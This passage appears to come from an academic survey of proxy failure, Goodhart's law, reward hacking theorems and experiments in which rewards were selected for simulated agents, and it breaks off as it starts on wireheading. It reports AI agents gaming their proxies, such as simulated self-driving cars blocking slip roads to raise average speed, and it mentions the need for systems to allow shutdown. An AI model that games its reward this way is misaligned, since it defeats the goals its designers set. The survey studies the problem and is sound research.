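Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Neth calls their condition *Compactness*. It requires that, ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that reach any given level of true value within the available resources is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that either requires more resources than are available or has less true value than that level.

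Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under Compactness, maximising any such incomplete proxy can make the true value as low as you like, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Take a true value of 4. The feasible states worth at least 4 form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If an omitted feature has enough room to fall, the agent can beat that score by lowering that feature and using the freed resources to raise the features the proxy counts. The resulting state must then be worth less than 4. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would bring the true value down to about −5.7.

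Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. His example satisfies it, yet an agent that starts at $(2,2)$ and maximises happiness improves the world. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and in a particular case they may not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition themselves, so Neth is questioning how widely the theorem applies, not whether it is correct.

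He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we squeeze the true value into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula

$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}.$$

Every affordable state is now worth more than 0, so the set of states that reach level 0 includes all of them. This set is unbounded because the condition ignores the lower bounds, so compactness fails. But the ranking of the states is unchanged, so an agent that starts at $(3,3)$ and maximises happiness still makes the world worse.

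Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true value, some omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state, because it pushes every omitted feature to its lower bound. The condition holds for happiness and beauty, since beauty is 3.32 in the best state. But maximising the proxy can still improve on the present state, as it does in the case that starts at $(2,2)$.

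*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the world worse than it was at the start. In the example, states without beauty are worth at most 4.25, so the condition holds at $(3,3)$, which is worth 6, and fails at $(2,2)$, which is worth 4. How we scale the true value doesn't matter, because the condition depends only on the ranking of states.

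Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the agent will use up the omitted feature, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the status quo. Whether it would be worse depends on the case. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. He finds it plausible that if the papers lost all their significance, publishing more of them could never make up for the loss. That seems right for a department that does reasonable work now, but a department whose papers are already worthless would lose little.

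Proxy failure can also happen without Actual Balance. In a version of Neth's example with a third feature $z$, the true value is $x+y+z$, and $2^x + 2^y + 2^z$ cannot exceed 30. All three features start at 2.5, for a true value of 7.5. If either beauty or $z$ fell to zero, the other two features could rise to 3.86 each, for a true value of 7.7, so Actual Balance fails. But an agent that maximises happiness alone reduces both beauty and $z$ to zero and ends with a true value of 4.8.

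All these results describe where the agent ends up, not how fast it gets there. Neth accepts that a theory of how soon proxies fail would need stronger assumptions about how the agent searches.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Economists call the wider phenomenon Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

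In the *regressional* form, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

The *extremal* form occurs when selecting for the proxy leads to unfamiliar conditions, where its old relationship to the true value no longer holds. A gardener may find that plants grow better with more fertiliser, and then use so much that it kills them.

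In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Children with more books at home may read better because their parents read to them. Sending books to every home might then have little effect on how well children read.

The *adversarial* form involves people or other agents with their own aims. If a company pays its programmers for each bug they fix, some may write bugs in order to fix them.

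*Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four forms, describes the regressional one with a simple model. The proxy score $U$ is the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Suppose that value and error are independent, have a mean of zero, and follow normal distributions with the same variance. A candidate scores 4. Since nothing distinguishes value from error, each contributes half of the score on average, so the candidate's expected value is 2. If the variances differ, the expected value is

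$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

This result requires more than equal variances. If the value could only be +1 or −1, its expected value could not be 2, whatever the score.

In this model, a high score is disappointing but not harmful. A candidate who scores 6 has an expected value of 3, which is still better than 2, and anyone who knows the formula can correct for the error. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. This is partly convincing, because the relationship between score and value doesn't collapse here.

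When a test makes rare but very large errors, choosing the top scorer from a larger pool can give a worse result. Suppose candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test usually measures them exactly, but each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that adds 10 to their score. The top scorer's true value averages 1.5 with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 100. With 1,000 candidates it falls to 1.4, because at least one score is probably faulty, and a faulty score beats all the accurate ones.

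El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result of this kind. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a *strong* one, where it harms the goal. Which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur.

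### Whether any proxy is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when it is possible to find a proxy that is safe to increase in any way. An agent's *policies* are its rules for choosing actions. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies such that one has the higher proxy reward and the other has the higher true reward. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

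Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe, because any choice of rooms with a higher proxy score has at least as high a true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less.

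A proxy can also leave out differences in importance. Counting each room as 1 is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though it is worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxies become unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and each room is again worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true value. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 0.5, but higher on the true value, at 1.5.

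Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If every policy is available, including random ones, the only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. Ruling out policies with a poor proxy score doesn't help. But if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, and they don't all behave alike, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way.

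This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever switch between them. There may be some way for a dishwashing robot to solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. So a hackable proxy may still work well in practice. The theorem implies that designers can rarely rely on the proxy alone for safety. They also have to limit which policies the agent can adopt, or how hard it searches.

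A proxy can fail badly even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a small reward for an intermediate step. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 time steps before it can try again, so the average is about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every time step spent at the halfway point, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. Similarly, someone who saves money to travel can come to care so much about saving that they never go.

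### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Most designers choose a proxy because it seems to go with what they want in ordinary circumstances, and they don't need a guarantee that covers every possible policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking accordingly. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations reached by a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy did.

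In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars are supposed to shorten everyone's journeys. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a good proxy. But the self-driving cars maximise it by blocking the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moves freely, while the cars stuck on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

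Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains. Let $G$ be the gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde G$ the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. If the correlation is $r$, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. It is zero if the agent encounters each situation and takes each action as often as before, and it grows quickly if the agent spends much of its time in situations that used to be rare.

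Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 1.2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35. If $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is therefore better evidence that the true reward has risen if the agent achieved it by fairly ordinary means.

This suggests subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour from the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments: the traffic simulation, a simulated pandemic, a simulated diabetes patient, a chatbot that learns from estimates of human ratings, and a simple grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

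| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Maximising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty did better every time.

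In the diabetes simulation, where the proxy overweights the price of insulin, a penalty only on unusual actions brought no improvement over the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the table also depends on how unusual the resulting situations are.

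The results in the last column are better than a designer could expect in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths in each environment and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who has to use a proxy can't see the true reward, and would need another way to choose the strength. In the chatbot experiment, even the "true" reward was only the score from a larger model of human ratings. The experiments are still good evidence that a suitable penalty exists in a variety of tasks.

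### Holding back, changing the proxy and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that leaves the omitted features as they are. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at $(3,3)$ and keeps beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, which gives a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. In general, if the agent never changes the omitted features, a suitable proxy goes up only when the true value does. This is difficult to arrange, because someone would have to stop the agent from affecting things that nobody has listed.

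They also suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. The true value rises if resources move from features where they make little difference to those where they make a lot. So the agent's owner could repeatedly pick out the features where resources make the most and the least difference, let the agent trade one against the other, and hold everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best state, given Compactness and some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and cost functions. Neth objects that the owner would have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes, and an owner who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

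Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. Someone who follows it chooses the best proxy they can, lets the agent maximise it, and stops when things start to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and start again. At $(3,3)$, they would stop soon after the true value reached 6.58. They would only need to know whether the true value was rising or falling.

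Even that can be hard to tell. The harm may appear years later, or in something that nobody can measure. Things may also get worse because of a natural disaster while the proxy is helping. With AI systems, the advice also assumes that the system lets people switch it off. Neth thinks that ensuring this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

A more accurate measure is sometimes worth the extra resources it takes. In the example, maximising happiness gives a true value 2.4 below the best possible, so measuring beauty as well would be worthwhile if the resources it took were worth less than 2.4.

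Neth also considers whether it helps to obey the axioms of rational choice, such as preferring $a$ to $c$ if you prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. Obeying them doesn't help with this problem, because an agent that consistently maximises a bad proxy obeys them too.

### Whether proxy failure is inherent in pursuing goals

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid people for every dead rat they delivered because they feared the plague. Later they paid for tails instead, because the corpses had become a nuisance. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats with no tails in the city. Some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

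John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use this story to introduce a general theory of "proxy failure", a term they coined. They argue that the same process occurs in governments, companies, machine learning, animal courtship and the brain. In each case, a *regulator* rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for some goal. The regulator can be a government that pays for rat tails or a peahen that chooses a mate by his plumage. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be aware of the goal.

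John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators depend on proxies. First, a regulator often can't observe the goal directly. For example, nobody could keep a continuous count of Hanoi's rats. Second, it can't foresee every consequence of what it rewards. Third, it has to compare its options consistently, which requires putting them on a single scale.

They then argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions: the regulator's rewards depend on the proxy, and some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. People in Hanoi, for example, could obtain tails by killing rats or by breeding them. Agents who look for the easiest way to raise the proxy will tend to find methods like breeding. Blind selection among random variations can also find such methods, even if no one is cheating.

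John and colleagues accept that some proxies keep working. Some signals are impossible to fake, and inflated school grades can still show who did better. They expect failure to be limited where the regulator is under pressure. A peahen that chooses poor mates leaves fewer surviving offspring, so selection acts against her way of choosing. Some human institutions face much less pressure of this kind, so their proxies can keep failing for a long time.

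The results above about omitted features, hackable proxies and correlated proxies are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. The theory of John and colleagues, by contrast, is a generalisation from cases, supported by an informal argument about causes. They say that a central hypothesis of the theory, that failure becomes more likely as systems become more complex, still needs rigorous testing. Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms are a classification and do not imply how often each form occurs.

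The cases can't show how common proxy failure is either. John and colleagues list more than 20 examples. For most, they cite earlier work claiming that the proxy failed, and for the rest, including all those from neuroscience, they make the claim themselves, so proxies that worked had little chance of getting onto the list. A study by Pan and colleagues comes closer to measuring a rate. Skalse and colleagues report that maximising the proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of the study's 9 settings. But Pan and colleagues designed those proxies by hand to study the problem, so the rate for proxies in general could be quite different.

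One of the commentators published alongside the theory finds it misleading to speak of "goals" and "agents" in everything from physiology to economics, and argues that a fully general account should treat proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control. In the article itself, John and colleagues defend such language as useful and concise. Their defence is reasonable as long as the words refer to something researchers can identify independently. It is clear what the officials in Hanoi wanted, but much less clear what the goal of a market is, and without an agreed goal nobody can establish that a proxy has diverged from it.

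Another commentator disputes the story of the rats, arguing that counting dead rats wasn't a faulty proxy and that the sewers the French had built in a tropical city were an ideal home for rats. The tailless rats and the rat farms show that people exploited the bounty, but they don't show how many rats there would have been without it. Neth raises the same difficulty about stopping when things get worse, because a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that the proxy caused it.

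The theory is also hard to refute, because a proxy's failure counts as evidence of the pressure, while its success can be explained by something holding the pressure back. The claim about regulators is easier to test. Researchers could list proxies without knowing how they had turned out, rate how much each regulator suffers when its proxy goes wrong, and check whether proxies fail more often where the regulator suffers least.

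## Simulated agents whose rewards were selected for fitness

Most of the proxies in the previous section were guesses about what would correlate with the goal. In a simulation, researchers can instead choose a proxy by its results. They test thousands of different rewards on the same limited learner, running it for a full lifetime with each, and keep the reward that leads to the highest fitness.

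### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this procedure into a definition. Let $A$ be a learner with a particular learning algorithm and particular senses, and let $R_A$ be the set of reward functions it could have. The learner starts life in an environment $E$, which varies from life to life with probabilities $P$. Its life produces a history $h$, and a fitness function $F$ gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

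$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

The selected reward is the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness over the environments it might face. The learner learns only from $r$ and never receives the true evaluation, $F$.

Because the definition includes the learner, two learners in the same world can have different optimal rewards. If $R_A$ includes a reward that matches fitness exactly, the optimal reward must do at least as well as that one. The experiments show how much better it can do and what it rewards.

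### A dislike of thirst

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water is in another. Their locations stay fixed during the agent's life but differ between lives. When the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one time step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step, so an agent that drinks and then walks straight to food five steps away can still eat when it arrives about 59% of the time.

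The agent learns by a standard method called Q-learning. For each action $a$ in each situation $s$, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward to expect. After each action it receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

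Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They judged each one at the learning rate and the amount of random action that suited it best, so no reward lost merely because of bad settings. This was the best:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
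| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

This reward is higher for a hungry agent when it isn't thirsty, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. The agent gained more fitness than one with the best "fitness-based" reward, which can only distinguish being fed from being hungry.

The reason is probably how quickly the agent learns that water is useful. With the best reward, its first drink immediately raises its reward from −0.05 to −0.01. With a fitness-based reward, drinking leads to reward only if the agent then reaches the food in time and eats, and Q-learning needs many repetitions to pass the credit back along the path. This resembles Robson's argument that individuals have descendants too rarely to learn from them.

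Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst during hunger, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, with performance peaking at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but they made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent didn't eat often enough. Freedom from thirst is a useful proxy for fitness in this world, but it fails when the reward gives it too much weight.

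Some numbers in the table have no clear purpose. A fed agent gets twice as much reward when it is thirsty as when it is not, which looks backwards. Singh and colleagues leave the fed states out of their analysis because those states rarely occur, and this difference may have little effect on fitness.

The small negative rewards for hunger probably serve to keep the agent trying new actions. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run, but it can change what a learner tries. The agent's estimates of each action's value start close to zero, so if hunger carries a negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't. Rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger and a positive number for being fed did very poorly.

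### Opening boxes before there is any food

The second experiment puts two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box contains food, but when the agent opens it, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step, while the box is half-open. An open box closes again with a probability of 10% per step. The agent gains fitness only by eating.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated an agent in two versions of an environment with boxes. In one, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and the boxes contain food throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first half. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions for each version, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) gives the best ones in full.

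| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

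Both rewards make opening a box worthwhile even if the agent eats nothing. In the second version, an agent with the best reward spends the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. This adds nothing to its fitness, but it learns where the boxes are and how to open them, so when food appears it begins eating at close to its full rate. An agent with a fitness-based reward has to learn this after the food appears.

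The reward also changes the behavior the agent ends up with. With a fitness-based reward, the agent mostly waits beside one box until the box closes, which takes ten steps on average. With the best reward, it runs back and forth between the two boxes, which takes fewer steps on average and yields more food. Here, too, the reward can be too strong. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents didn't stop to eat.

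Psychologists call behaviour "intrinsically motivated" when an animal finds it rewarding for its own sake. In a 1950 study by Harry Harlow, rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Singh and colleagues summarise the evidence against one explanation, that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led them to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. The enjoyment also persists when exploring no longer leads to food, whereas learned rewards fade.

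The boxes experiment shows how selection could produce an inborn taste of this kind, but not that monkeys got theirs this way. Singh and colleagues conclude that enjoying play and enjoying food differ in degree, since both only predict reproductive success and food does so more directly.

### Which limits a substitute can make up for

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replaced evolution with a designer and asked when the agent's reward should differ from the designer's. They distinguished six types of agent by their reward and other settings, such as how many steps ahead they plan.

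| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Their main conjecture is that E often outperforms B, meaning that a designer who has found a limited agent's best settings could still gain by changing its reward. Finding the best settings is rarely feasible, so the experiments compare A with D instead. This is a weaker test, because better settings might have closed some of the gap.

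In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the others. The designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird sees the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, the bird predicts zero reward for every action and moves at random.

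Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten, so it favours actions the bird has not tried lately. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on worms and on the bonus.

A bird that doesn't plan acts randomly whatever its reward. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. The benefit disappeared at depth 8, where the bird could plan far enough ahead to reach the worm from anywhere on the grid.

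In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It also treats its current view as all the relevant information, so it can't take into account which corridors it has just found empty. Sorg and colleagues measured worms per step over 200,000 steps, and the last column converts these rates into totals.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
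|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms does far worse than one with no reward at all, because it expects food where it has found food before and gets stuck. The best internal reward weights the bonus for neglected actions almost seven times as heavily as eating a worm, so the bird keeps searching the corridors. It still gets only about 65% as many worms as the unlimited agent, which remembers where it has looked. Singh and colleagues found the same ranking in shorter lives of 10,000 steps. The bird got about 409 worms with the best reward, 61 when moving randomly and 1 with the fitness-based reward.

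Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an agent without limits needs no substitute goal. They write that E and F should not differ, because an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's reward perfectly. But that is a reason to expect C and F to be equal. E and F would be equal only if the right reward removed every limit, and it falls well short of doing so for the bird in the table.

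*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists the claim about unlimited agents as an existing result, citing only Sorg and colleagues and giving no proof. The claim follows almost directly from the definitions. An unlimited agent can follow any rule for choosing its next action from its past observations. If agent C already follows the rule that scores best by the designer's standard, no change of reward can make it score higher.

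This sense of "unlimited" is very demanding, however. The bird in the second experiment could plan without limit, but it still gained enormously from a substitute goal because its memory was poor. More computing power would remove the need for a substitute goal only if a lack of computing power had created that need.

### The cost of finding a good reward

Searching thousands of reward functions takes far more computation than the agent itself uses. This hardly matters if the designer can reuse the result many times, or if evolution did the searching. But a designer with a single agent and a fixed amount of computation might do better to use it all for planning.

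Bratman and colleagues tested this by making the agent use its own computing time to search for rewards. One part of their program tries out rewards and favours those that raise the designer's score, while another part plans using the current reward. They compared this program with an ordinary planner that had the same computing time per decision.

In a small foraging world, the program that searched for rewards did better than the ordinary planner with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and it played perfectly when it could look 11 steps ahead. This threshold depends on the task and on the rewards available, which here included a strong hint in the form of a bonus based on the distance to the food.

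The same method worked in the board game Othello. The designer's reward depended only on the result of the game, with a draw worth half as much as a win and a loss worth nothing. The program's substitute was a count of the pieces on the board, weighted by square. Searching for the weights nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest settings, but the program still scored better than an ordinary planner given equal time. Both played against one fixed opponent, so some of the learned weights may suit only that opponent.

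This seems to contradict Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess agent only for winning, but the Othello program's weights came from the results of games, and the program kept correcting them. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar passage from the same textbook and agree that designers should be wary of putting their own ideas about how to succeed into a reward. They attribute the success of their best rewards to extensive search.

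### Rewards that evolve and rewards that a network learns

In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the computer tries every reward on a list, with no simulated births or deaths. David Ackley and Michael Littman's earlier simulation, described in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), was closer to biology. Singh and colleagues describe Ackley and Littman's simulation as directly evolving the secondary rewards that an animal would normally learn, so selection did part of what learning does on the 6×6 grid.

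Several later projects let the inborn rewards evolve. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya did this in 2008 while keeping a separate, predefined task reward. In the same year, Stefan Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Such rewards are little help to an agent like the bird that can't see the worm, because it can't do what is best by the designer's reward and needs a reward for doing something else.

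*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes the opposite approach of making fitness itself the reward. In one version, an agent gains 1 for every birth and loses 1 for every death, scaled by how similar its genes are to those of the agent that was born or died. If Sorg and colleagues are right, limited agents should often do better with some substitute for fitness. Comparing the proposed agents with others that have evolved tastes for food or safety would test this directly.

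Trying every reward is practical only for short lists, and the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes nearly exhaustive search as time-consuming. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead used a neural network as the reward function. The network takes the agent's whole life history as input and produces a reward at each step. The agent learns only from these rewards, and over many lives the network's parameters shift towards values that lead agents to earn more of the designer's reward.

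In one simulated world, object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The values stay the same within a life. The learned reward leads a new agent to try A and C once each, stick to the better one, and avoid B. In another world, A and C swap values every 250 attempts. The reward for the agent's current favourite turns negative shortly before each swap, so the agent's habit of choosing it weakens by the time the values change.

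Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents by reversing the effects of the movement actions, adding diagonal moves, and replacing the learning algorithm. The learned reward still helped after each change. A previously learned policy, which specified actions instead of rewards, did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, but did poorly once the actions were reversed. This fits Robson and Samuelson's explanation of why animals have goals and not just fixed responses.

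Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that has to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each new agent had only 4,000 steps to learn. Agents with a learned reward succeeded more often than agents with the detailed rewards designers had written for these tasks, and they did equally well when the door or button was in a new position. But the learned reward contained knowledge about a particular family of tasks, and success fell considerably when the network was trained on ten kinds of task and tested on five new kinds.

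In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), language models write the rewards as short programs, and there is no outside measure of fitness. A reward is kept if the agent trained on it scores at least as well on that reward as every other agent in the population, and better than random behaviour. This selects for rewards that agents can learn to pursue, whether or not pursuing them is useful.

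Bolouri and colleagues tested usefulness separately on ten card-handling tasks they had fixed in advance. A controller that learned to switch between 15 of the resulting agents did better after 10,000 rounds of practice than agents that had trained on each task from scratch for 20,000. The comparison leaves out the training that produced the 15 agents, so it shows that their skills were reusable but doesn't show that this method produced them with the least training.

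### How the designs favour substitutes

The researchers in the earlier experiments chose both the worlds and the candidate rewards. Singh and colleagues picked the reward values for the boxes after trying various rewards in that world, and they set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. Sorg and colleagues chose each bonus because they expected it to make up for the limit they had given the agent. These choices are reasonable for showing that substitutes *can* help, but they make the results a poor guide to how often substitutes help or how much they usually help.

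Sorg and colleagues included one task from other researchers, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for height helped at every level of detail in the agent's representation except the coarsest. But height is an obvious choice of reward in this task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a search could find less obvious substitutes.

Some of the rewards also give the agent information it otherwise lacks. The bird that can't see the worm has no memory of where it has been, but its bonus depends on those past locations. The network of Zheng and colleagues stores what each object was worth, which its agents don't remember. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra memory rather than the change of goal. A fairer comparison would give the same memory to an agent with the designer's reward. The thirst experiment doesn't have this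 problem, because its reward depends only on hunger and thirst, which the agent can always sense.

Most of the early experiments also test a reward in the same kind of world where the search selected it. In one exception, Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards between two different worlds. In the first, the agent can't tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the second, a fan usually blows it away from the food. The agent's model of the world is wrong in both, and the best rewards penalise going where its predictions have often failed. The numbers for the swap are in worms per step.

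| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Selected in the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Selected in the fan world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that takes the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Both rewards transfer well, but the two worlds have the same kind of difficulty and the same solution, so the transfer doesn't show what happens when a reward's original advantage disappears.

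An exhaustive search also can't show whether gradual selection would find the same reward. The search tested every candidate, so it couldn't miss the peak at a thirst penalty of 0.04, but a population that changes by small mutations might settle on a worse reward.

A single experiment could address both questions. Researchers could start with agents that have no dislike of thirst, let their rewards mutate, and see whether the penalty evolves towards 0.04. They could then change the world so that thirsty agents can eat. The agents should keep making trips to the water, and the researchers could measure how much these trips reduce fitness and how many generations pass before the dislike disappears.

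## Agents that can alter their own reward signal

The simulated agents on the grid could raise their reward only by eating, drinking or opening boxes, not by changing the reward signal directly. Robots and animals compute their rewards inside their own bodies, so they may find a way to change the signal. Whether they will use it depends on how they choose their actions.

### Rewards and the states they report

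Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that plays chess. A judge looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends the agent its value, $u(s)$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward that arrives is

$$r = d_s(u(s)).$$

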